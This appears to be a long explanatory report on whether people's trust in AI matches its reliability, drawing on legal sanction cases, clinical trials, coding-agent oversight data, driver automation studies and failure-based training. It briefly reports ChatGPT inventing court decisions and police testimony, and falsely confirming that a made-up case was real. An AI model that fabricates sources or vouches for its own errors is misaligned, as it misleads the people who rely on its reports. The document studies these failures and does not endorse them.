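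Something other than irreversibility may have lowered trust in the email task. The students also rated the email as less successful than the other results (3.70, compared with 4.30 or more), which is a good reason to trust the AI less. The email also reached another person and could embarrass the sender. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. The stakes were also imaginary, because the students used a test email account and mock documents.

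Treating irreversible actions differently is reasonable, though. Suppose Ruth would notice and undo a share *u* of her mistakes before they did any harm. If undoing them costs her nothing, a mistake then costs her (1 − *u*)*L* on average instead of *L*, and her threshold for skipping a check rises to

*c*/((1 − *u*)*L*).

If a check costs £1 and a mistake costs £100, she can normally accept an error rate of up to 1%. If she would catch and undo nine out of ten mistakes afterwards, she can accept up to 10%. For an email, *u*, the chance of catching and undoing a mistake, is close to zero. It is also close to zero for a mistake that she could easily undo but never notices, and people seem less alert to that.

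This could be a problem for advice. The students gave their highest trust rating to comparing internships, even though choosing the wrong job could harm a student more than a clumsy email. They could ignore the agent's recommendation, so it may have felt safe. The chatbot's answer about the painkiller is also only advice until Ruth swallows the tablet. She may feel less need for caution than if an agent were about to order the tablets for her, even though she can't undo taking them.

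### Invented cases in court

Lawyers face consequences for relying on AI. In 2023, the New York court hearing *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The story made headlines around the world. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Willison (2025) recalled expecting the story to keep lawyers from making the same mistake, and called that expectation naive.

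The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has kept a database of such cases since 2025. At the end of 2025, it held an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026, it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

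Some of these lawyers knew the risk unusually well. In January 2026, a lawyer at a large Delaware firm filed a brief with made-up citations and quotations. According to the judge's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the other side pointed out the errors, and the next day the lawyer admitted having used AI to revise the text without verifying the citations, blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements.

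Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and led some of its training. Firm policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed the firm's course on AI ethics. The judge fined the lawyer $2,500 but spared the firm because of these precautions. The judge also saw no point in ordering more training, since the lawyer already taught it. The lawyer later accepted full responsibility.

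In another 2026 case, from Pennsylvania, a lawyer who had been fined $2,500 for made-up cases filed another motion with an invented case, and the court doubled the penalty to $5,000. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which the judge took the repetition as a sign of "inability or unwillingness" to change. This is hard to reconcile with the optimistic view, because the lawyer had already experienced the same kind of error on the same kind of task, had been unmistakably corrected, and had suffered a far worse consequence than a wasted trip to the cinema.

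### What court cases leave out

Neither the two careless lawyers nor the 2,334 decisions show that knowing about AI's errors is useless. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, doesn't track all use of AI in court. It includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it leaves out a lawyer who learned from *Mata*, checked every citation and deleted the invented ones.

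To find out how often awareness fails to prevent these errors, a researcher would also need the number of filings in which people used AI. The known cases would make up almost 5% of 50,000 such filings, but only about 0.05% of 5 million. Charlotin, who has looked at more of these cases than most people, told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The database also covers people who represent themselves, who may never have heard of *Mata*.

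The rise in 2025 is equally hard to interpret. Lawyers could have become more careful each year and still produced more cases if they used AI much more often. The count has since fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models. Greater care could also have contributed, but we can't tell the two effects apart from a count of failures. Recent figures may also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. The end-of-2025 total and the four quarterly figures add up to 2,102, about 230 fewer than the database now holds. The difference is presumably older decisions that were found later.

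Some invented citations go unnoticed too, but courts are better than most places at exposing them, because part of the opposing lawyers' job is to find faults in a brief. Opposing lawyers reported the errors in both the Delaware and the Pennsylvania case. Nobody has a similar interest in finding faults in Ruth's medical advice. If lawyers skip checks when an opponent will almost certainly read their work, people who face no such scrutiny may well skip them more often. This comparison is only suggestive, because a lawyer may have dozens of citations to check and Ruth has one question.

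### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, which avoids the problem of counting only failures. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

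The physicians who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 21). If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, scores in those cases differed by about 28 points.

That is a large effect for people who had been taught to expect errors, but not all of it is overreliance. In the three altered cases, one group had good advice and the other had bad advice, so even a physician who recognised and ignored every wrong recommendation might have scored lower than the first group for lack of help. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled.

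The trial shows that wrong AI advice can worsen trained professionals' work, even when they are free to ignore the advice and can consult other sources. It can't show whether the training helped, because all of the physicians had taken it. It also can't show the effect of high stakes, because both groups worked on paper cases and no patient could come to harm.

### Why people skip checks that matter

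Lawyers caught citing invented cases often blame a deadline. The Pennsylvania lawyer argued that the time to object was about to run out, but the judge replied that the court would readily have granted an extension. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a lawyer in a Delaware federal case said the filing had arrived at the last minute. These explanations are self-serving, so they are weak evidence of what happened. Time pressure is still a plausible cause, because urgent matters are often serious ones. For example, Ruth is most likely to ask about a painkiller when she is in pain and wants to take it now.

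Whether people check also depends on what checking costs and who would be harmed by a mistake. Suppose a brief contains 30 citations and a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each. At $400 an hour, checking them all costs $2,000. If the only possible loss were a $2,500 fine, *c*/*L* would be 80%, and a lawyer who cared about nothing else would save money by skipping the check unless a fine was very likely. Real lawyers also risk their reputation and their licence, but the client may have far more to lose than the lawyer who should do the checking. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the court fined the lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony for the appeal.

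When several people share a task, each may assume that someone else has done the checking. The Delaware lawyer left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In a Kansas patent case, one lawyer admitted to the federal court that he had used AI to help research and draft a brief without confirming that the authorities it produced were accurate. The court sanctioned four lawyers in all, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 80% of the invented cases working alone. Together they should miss only 4%. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 50%, together they miss 25%, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss.

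People can come to treat an AI as the second reviewer. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have deferred to the AI partly because doing so spread the responsibility. Holding people accountable for the result seems to help. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who were accountable for their accuracy relied less on faulty automated aids. A signature on a court filing is meant to create that kind of accountability, and judges insist that lawyers can't delegate it, but a lawyer can still sign without opening the cases cited.

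Another explanation, from Johnson, is that high-stakes questions also tend to be difficult, which leaves people less able to judge the answers. The images were hard to interpret and participants had no other source to turn to, so looking for longer may only have made them less sure of themselves. Rereading the chatbot's answer about the painkiller wouldn't help Ruth either, because she doesn't know how the two drugs interact. In everyday life, then, people can look careless about serious matters when they really don't know enough to judge the answers.

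More effort helps only if it leads to a source that can settle the question. The lawyers could have looked up the decisions. The Pennsylvania lawyer reported checking the citations, but with an AI-assisted research tool. Legal research tools that search a database before answering have invented material at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer tools may do better, but a second AI can share the weaknesses of the first. The lawyer in *Mata* asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citation. Ruth could likewise ask the chatbot to confirm its answer about the painkiller, and she might then feel that she had been careful.

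## How does trust change over months of ordinary use?

Few of the experiments described so far lasted more than two hours, but Ruth may use her chatbot for years. Over that time she could get better at telling which answers to check, or she could just use it more and check it less. Either would look like growing trust. To tell them apart, researchers have to know how reliable the system was on each task as well as how people used it, and studies of everyday use seldom record both.

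### Experienced users of a coding agent

The most detailed records come from Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In late 2025 and early 2026, it asked permission before each action by default. Users could turn these requests off (full auto-approval) and could interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users.

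| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

*A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.*

Anthropic thinks people supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, and the company thinks they may have become better at judging when to do so. Another possibility is that users become complacent because they get tired of approval requests, switch them off and stop following the details.

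The extra interruptions don't show how trust changed, because people interrupt for many reasons. In 32% of cases, they supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue on their own.

The rise could even have happened without any change in how attentive people were. Suppose users always interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. Moving from 20% to 40% auto-approval would then raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%. The gap between 1% and 21% is large, but someone who is asked about every action can refuse it instead of interrupting. (The sum is rough, because Anthropic counted auto-approval by session and interruptions by turn.)

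The experienced users were also unusually active. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in mid-February had averaged about five sessions a day. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have left long before reaching that point. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step.

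Some figures suggest that trust followed reliability. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If staff intervened less because the agent had improved, their trust changed as it should. But these staff know the product unusually well, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

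For agents that outside companies built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. People may supervise complex tasks less just because approving more steps is tedious, even if the agent is more likely to fail.

### Interruptions that catch mistakes

Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 50 of 1,000 turns, and the user interrupts 90 of the 1,000. A user who interrupts at random will catch about four or five of the mistakes, while one with a good sense of when the agent goes wrong might catch 40. Both interrupt 9% of turns, so a researcher has to know which turns contained mistakes to tell good supervision from complacency.

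Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and had to approve or refuse the agent's actions. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with the share falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures in August 2026, when it replaced the requests with an automatic check as the default on several of its plans, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests badly.

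The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with complacency, but people who click through quickly also reach the fiftieth request sooner, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The study covers only single sessions, so it can't show how months of experience affect trust.

Ordinary users approve 97% of these requests, but that alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found an error, but they evidently read plans more closely than commands. So both readings of the February figures could be partly right. An experienced user may monitor the overall direction of the work well and still approve a dangerous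 command.

To test how experience changes supervision, a researcher could follow a group of users and plant the same errors in their tenth, hundredth and seven-hundredth sessions. If their supervision becomes better targeted, they should catch at least as many errors in later sessions, with fewer needless interruptions. They should also step in more when the agent gets worse. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

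Learning this way would be harder for Ruth than for a programmer. Anthropic points out that people can test software before releasing it, whereas in some fields checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

### What developers say about their trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them about AI every year. The share of respondents using AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, while the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 72% to 60%, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In 2026, 62% had a favourable view.

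In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33% of respondents said they trusted the accuracy of AI output and 46% said they distrusted it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) replaced the trust scale with a choice between statements, which makes it harder to tell how trust changed.

| When developers trust AI output at work (2026) | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
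| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The two figures can't be compared, because a developer who trusts only what is easy to verify could have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and counted among the 87% in 2026 without changing their mind. The 2025 survey had caused a similar problem by adding a neutral option, which drew some people away from the other answers.

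The new question is still the better one because it specifies what AI would be trusted to do, as O'Neill thought pollsters should. Only one developer in fifteen would trust AI with important decisions. Among developers who write software with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair systems that customers depend on, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Developers seem to consider both the stakes and how easily they can check the work when deciding whether to rely on AI. But company rules could produce the same pattern, and fewer developers may do the riskier work in the first place.

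People who trust what they can verify don't necessarily verify it. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which surveyed 1,100 people in April, 63% said they rarely or never let AI agents run entirely on autopilot. But Anthropic found that, before the automatic check became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. These figures don't prove that developers exaggerate their caution, because they cover different people and someone can watch an agent closely without approving every step.

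The April survey also found that the share of respondents who used agents at work had risen from 31% to 59% since 2025, while the share with strong concerns about accuracy had fallen from 57% to 47%. Agents had improved, so less concern may have been justified, and the respondents were different people. Anyone can take part in the annual survey, as Our World in Data notes, and those who do are not a random sample of developers. The surveys show that use became heavier and suggest that many developers have sensible rules about when to rely on AI, but they can't show whether developers learned those rules from experience.

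### Three surveys at a German university

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) covers more general users. It ran three surveys of students and staff at a German university campus over about six months, but may not have followed the same people throughout.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Used AI daily | 52.4% | 63.8% | 95.7% |
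| Rated reliability of AI (1–8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Used AI for difficult problems | 52.4% | 52.8% | 73.9% |
| Felt able to check answers to complex problems | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

Some people dropped out and others joined between waves. Students made up 43% of the first group and 61% of the third. The rise in daily use, from 11 of 21 people to 22 of 23, is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may partly reflect the change in who took part.

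The evidence that confidence fell is weak. In the first wave, 13 of 20 people were confident, compared with 13 of 22 in the third. With groups this small, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20 percentage points or more, and confidence had risen in the second wave. For merely difficult problems, confidence fell further, from 86% to 68%, but chance could also explain that drop.

Even a real fall in people's confidence that they can check AI's answers would be hard to interpret. Hümmer and colleagues worry that people are giving AI harder problems while losing the ability to judge the results. But people should also become less confident when they discover how convincing a wrong answer can look, and that would be progress. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to test how well participants could find errors, which they acknowledge they didn't do.

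The survey included four mathematical problems. In the third wave, 94% reportedly believed that their solution to the hardest one was right, while 48% solved it. This gap is probably overstated, because only people who had used ChatGPT were asked whether their solution was right, while the 48% seems to cover all participants.

There is one weak sign that participants' trust became better matched to AI's reliability. The share who thought that AI got all simple problems right rose from 22% in the first wave to 48% in the third. For complex problems, the share was about 5% in both of those waves but 18% in the second, so the figures are unstable. If the difference between simple and complex problems is real, participants had begun to distinguish more sharply between the tasks, which Lee and See would call better resolution. However, they were distinguishing tasks by how hard people find them,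 which is an unreliable guide to where AI fails.

### Drivers who get used to automation

Cars with partial automation can steer and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021) describes a study by Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American car insurers, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them. Ten had a Volvo with a system that both steered and kept its distance. By the end of the month, the odds that these drivers would take their hands off the wheel or handle a phone or other device while using the system had more than doubled.

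Unlike the coding agent, a car's automation changes little in a month, so better technology can't explain why the drivers supervised it less. They may have started out too nervous and then found that it steered well. But four weeks of driving gave them almost no evidence about rare, dangerous failures, which Kalra and Paddock estimate take millions of miles to measure. As far as those failures are concerned, the drivers used the automation more and supervised it less without good reason.

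In 2024, the Institute reported a similar trial in which 14 people drove a Tesla for a month with Autopilot on. The car warned them when it detected too little force on the steering wheel. Over the weeks, drivers responded faster, so fewer warnings escalated. But around the warnings they looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving, and afterwards they took their hands off the wheel again sooner. They had learned a lot from frequent, low-stakes warnings, but mostly how to meet the car's requirement for force on the wheel.

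Other evidence is more favourable to drivers. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT analysed almost 19,000 occasions when drivers of 21 Teslas switched off Autopilot during ordinary journeys. In nearly half of these cases, the driver was dealing with a tricky situation, and the researchers found no sign that trust had seriously weakened drivers' ability to respond. This supports the idea of targeted supervision. But the analysis started from moments when drivers took over, so it reveals less about moments when they should have and didn't. The count of interruptions in Claude Code has the same limitation.

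In a 2016 survey of Tesla owners, Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns found that automation failures, such as losing track of the lane, were very common but that owners did not see them as risky. In *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), they surveyed 109 Tesla drivers and found that trust in Autopilot had risen over time whether or not the driver had experienced a failure.

This counts against the optimistic view, though less than it may seem. A driver who sees one harmless failure in thousands of miles of good steering has reason to trust the system more than on the first day. Drivers also reported their early trust from memory, and those who stopped using Autopilot after a fright were less likely to take the survey. Still, these drivers experienced the kind of small failures that are supposed to keep people careful, and those failures had no lasting effect on their overall trust. The survey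 did not measure whether drivers had learned the more useful lesson of watching more closely on the particular roads where Autopilot had failed them.

### Voice assistants and the retreat to simple tasks

Drivers kept using automation that had failed them, but users of voice assistants such as Siri often became more cautious. Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen interviewed 14 regular users for *"Like Having a Really Bad PA"* (2016) and found a large gap between what they expected and what the assistants could do. After failures, many kept to simple tasks, such as setting a timer or asking about the weather, and were reluctant to trust the assistant with complicated or sensitive ones, such as writing to somebody. People who knew more about technology were more willing to keep experimenting.

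People could have learned from small errors how far to rely on these assistants. The assistants of the time were good at timers and bad at conversation, so it made sense to use them for timers. People could equally have been avoiding other tasks, as Omar did when he refused to ask about train times. Both explanations predict the same behavior until the assistant improves, when people who avoid it won't find out. Another sign of avoidance would be giving up tasks that never went wrong. Interviews at one point in time can't detect either of these signs.

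For *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023), Amanda Baughan and colleagues collected 199 examples of failures from users and combined them with interviews and a survey. Some kinds of failure harmed trust more than others, and it was particularly harmful when an assistant picked up speech that the user had not meant for it. After a failure, people often stopped using the assistant for that task for a short time, then went back to using it much as before.

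The first part of that pattern is encouraging because people tied the failure to a task instead of condemning the whole assistant. The return is harder to judge. People may have gone back cautiously and checked whether the assistant now got the task right, which would have given them the evidence that Omar denies himself. Or they may have gone back because their annoyance had faded, without learning anything lasting. A lesson that wears off in days or weeks is of little use to Ruth, who has a month between the film date and the painkiller.

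Baughan and colleagues also found that low-stakes tasks such as playing music helped rebuild trust after a failure. This complicates the optimistic view that everyday use teaches people caution. Everyday use contains far more successes than noticed errors, and people learn from the successes too. An assistant that plays the right song forty times in a row has shown that it can find songs, but people may also start trusting it again with messages and purchases.

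### When other people's habits are visible

Over months, people also see how others use AI. Ruth may notice that her friends paste a chatbot's answers straight into their messages, and decide that checking is fussy. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, the computer scientist Ahana Biswas (2026) simulated on a computer how such habits could spread. This is not the Biswas of the three-task experiment. The simulation contains no data about real people.

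In the simulation, 400 users face 100 tasks in turn. For each task, they can work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. Users who check learn how good the answer was, while those who don't get a weaker signal that tends to be too optimistic. Users choose whatever seems best given the effort of checking and what they believe about the AI.

Biswas then connected the users to one another and gave them a weak AI and hard tasks. When users only shared their experiences, their levels of trust became more alike, but average overreliance stayed at about 0.30, on a scale where accepting a wrong answer unchecked counts as 1 and accepting a partly right one counts as 0.5. Overreliance rose to about 0.51 when each user could also see how many neighbours accepted answers unchecked, and this made doing the same more attractive.

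A simplified version of the model shows how the feedback works. Let *u* be the share of people who use AI unchecked, *s* the strength of the social pull, *c* the advantage of being careful and *θ* how consistently people choose the option that seems better. The population settles where

*u* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*(*su* − *c*))).

As *u* grows, the social pull *su* grows with it and can outweigh *c*. With *θ* = 10, *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.25, the population can settle with either about 14% or about 86% of people using AI unchecked, depending on where it started. Two outcomes are possible only if *θs* is greater than 4 and *c* is within a narrow range, here about 0.23 to 0.27. Biswas found no such split in the full simulation, where users differ and keep learning. Overreliance rose smoothly as the social pull became stronger.

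The rise is expected, because Biswas wrote the social pull into the simulation's rules. The more informative results are that checking can decline without anyone becoming lazier or seeing fewer errors, and that swapping experiences alone doesn't cause the decline.

Biswas also found that overreliance fell again when users could see their neighbours checking. But Biswas set the influence of visible checking at more than three times that of visible unchecked use (1.0 against 0.3), so we can't infer much about real life from the size of the effect. Checking is also harder to see in real life. Ruth's friends can see the message she sends, but not the phone call she made to the pharmacist first.

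## Can small failures be used on purpose to teach better trust?

Ruth can't decide when her chatbot makes a mistake, what it gets wrong or whether she finds out, but an employer, a trainer or the chatbot's maker could. They could show her a wrong answer when it does no harm, make sure she notices it and explain what it implies for other questions. Sitkin recommended failures of roughly this kind.

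Trainers have staged failures for machine operators, office workers and airport security staff. The results matter most to Ruth if they carry over to failures unlike those in the training, because no training can cover every question she might ask.

### Operators who meet faults while learning

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 23 engineering students on a spacecraft simulation much like the one Reichenbach and colleagues used. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm and proposed a diagnosis. The researchers warned every student that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told these students which faults they had detected. The aid worked perfectly for the other students.

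All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Only warned | Warned and shown missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
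| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

The warning alone left most students unprepared for the first missed fault. The groups were tiny, and the 80% and 18% appear to be eight people out of ten and two out of eleven, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned did about as well as the others. They had apparently learned as much from one accidental failure as the others had from two arranged ones. The training's advantage was that students met their first failure when it could do no harm, whereas on a real spacecraft it might have killed the crew.

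Students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had seen. Those who had seen the aid miss faults watched the spacecraft more closely when it reported nothing, but they checked its diagnoses no more than the others did. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, in 2006, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch more closely when the aid reported nothing.

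Bahner and colleagues count this as good functional specificity, and they advise trainers to demonstrate a failure of every function. Trainers can do this with an aid that has two functions, but a chatbot has no short list of functions to work through. If people learn about chatbots in the same way, showing Ruth an error about film dates would make her more careful only about film dates.

Training on one kind of failure may leave people vulnerable to another. In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. The automation worked perfectly for some, made wrong diagnoses for others and missed faults for the rest. In a three-hour test a week later, all of them encountered both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned that the automation's weakness was missing faults,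 and so believed it when it did report one. The three groups also came out of training with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to make errors by relying on an imperfect aid. The spacecraft results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because experience of missed faults made one kind of error much rarer but left another as common as before.

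### Training that encourages mistakes

A different approach is to let learners make the mistakes themselves. In error management training, a trainer gives people a little basic information about, for instance, a computer program, then sets them difficult tasks without explaining how to do them. They inevitably make mistakes, and the trainer uses slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" to encourage them to welcome these mistakes.

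*Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. Each study compared error management training with either step-by-step instruction or free exploration without encouragement to make errors. The results below use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.80 means the average person in the higher-scoring group does better than 79% of the other group.

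| Comparison | *d* | Share of the comparison group that the average trainee beats |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.44 | 67% |
| Tests after the training had ended | 0.56 | 71% |
| Tasks similar to the trained ones | 0.20 | 58% |
| Tasks that needed a new solution | 0.80 | 79% |
| Compared only with free exploration | 0.19 | 58% |

The method therefore helped most with tasks unlike the training, the opposite of what happened on the spacecraft. The difference may come from what people learned. The spacecraft students learned that one function of an aid was unreliable, which is little evidence about its other function, while people in error management training learn a way of responding to any mistake. In *Self-regulation in error management training*, an experiment with 55 students, the training's benefits came through two skills: controlling frustration, and planning and monitoring one's own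 work. A learner who stops to ask why something went wrong can do the same with an unfamiliar problem.

Ruth seldom has a reason to stop and ask, but a trainer could prompt her to, and that may help. In the meta-analysis, encouraging people to learn from errors improved results slightly (*d* = 0.19), even when both groups explored freely.

Applying these results to trust requires considerable extrapolation. The learners in these studies made the errors themselves, whereas a wrong film date is the chatbot's error. Eighteen of the studies taught software, three taught database searching and three used a computerised decision task, so they measured how well people worked, not whether they knew when to rely on a machine. The "new" tasks were usually new problems in the same field, not a move from films to medicine. The large advantage on those tasks is also partly due to the comparison with people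 who had only followed instructions, since they are at a particular disadvantage when there are none to follow.

Feedback matters here too, as it did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Error management training had a clear advantage (*d* = 0.56) when the task made mistakes obvious and no significant advantage when it didn't, although the difference between the two sets of studies narrowly missed significance. One study of electronic searching found that step-by-step instruction worked better than error management training by about three quarters of a standard deviation. A database returns results whether the search was good or bad, much as a chatbot gives a fluent answer whether it is right or wrong.

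Trainers could also misjudge the method if they judge it by how well people do during practice. According to *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, people whose training helped them avoid errors did better during practice but worse on new tasks.

Learners may not need to make the mistakes themselves. Keith and Frese describe an experiment by Joung and colleagues in which firefighters read stories based on real incidents. One group read stories in which the commander made errors, such as underestimating the resources needed, while the other read stories in which everything went well. The first group then identified more problems in new scenarios. Ruth could likewise study bad answers that chatbots have given other people, including medical answers, without anyone having to mislead her.

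### Fake phishing emails

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated one such programme at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, the programme sent ten different fake emails to more than 19,500 employees, each of whom received about one a month.

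The medical centre randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group. Each lesson was either a page to read or a set of questions to answer, and was either general or about the email that had just fooled the employee. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page, so they never found out that they had failed a test.

Employees in the training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. Because the emails used different stories, this figure measures how well employees applied the lesson to new cases. The effect is statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails, some of which fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others about 30%.

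Unlike everyday chatbot errors, the lesson immediately made clear that the employee had made a mistake and explained how to avoid the next one. But in the median exercise, only 10% of recipients clicked, so the other 90% never saw it. Employees completed 24% of the lessons they were shown, and more than half of the visits lasted under ten seconds. So in a typical exercise, only two or three employees in a hundred finished a lesson.

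Ho and colleagues think the reason is that employees treat security as secondary to their work. A nurse who clicks on a fake email about holiday entitlement has patients to see, just as Ruth has a film to catch. Boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to be the reason, since people finished 23% of their first lessons and 24% of later ones.

Employees who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than others assigned to that format. The lessons may work when people do them, or careful people may be more likely to finish them. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation, because people who finished a lesson that only required reading showed no such benefit. But answering every question takes more commitment than clicking a button at the bottom of a page, so the people who finished the interactive lesson may still have been more careful to begin with.

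An earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, with 14,000 employees over 15 months, found no benefit from such lessons and some signs of harm. In their smaller follow-up, the lessons did no better than emails warning of consequences for future failures. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists. The effect of a reminder fades, and in some studies of more general security training, people's scores returned to their starting level within one to five months.

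### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners look at X-rays of thousands of bags, and hardly any contain a weapon. People become less inclined to report something that rare, and they miss more of the real cases. Many airports respond with *threat image projection*, which superimposes a stored picture of a weapon on the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns immediately whether they caught it. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its principles to suggestions about radar operators and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

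Suppose a screener checks 1,000 bags a day, and one bag in 100,000 contains a real weapon. The screener would see a real weapon about once every 100 working days. If the system adds a fake weapon to one bag in 100, the screener sees about ten fakes a day and has good reason to keep looking.

Threat image projection differs from a phishing exercise in ways that probably matter. Fake weapons appear throughout the working day, while the fake emails came about once a month. Screeners get feedback when they spot a fake weapon as well as when they miss one. Searching for weapons is also their main job, whereas spotting phishing interrupts a nurse's work. Most importantly, threat image projection makes targets more common for as long as it runs, so it doesn't depend on a lasting lesson. If an airport switched it off, there is no reason to expect the extra vigilance to survive for long.

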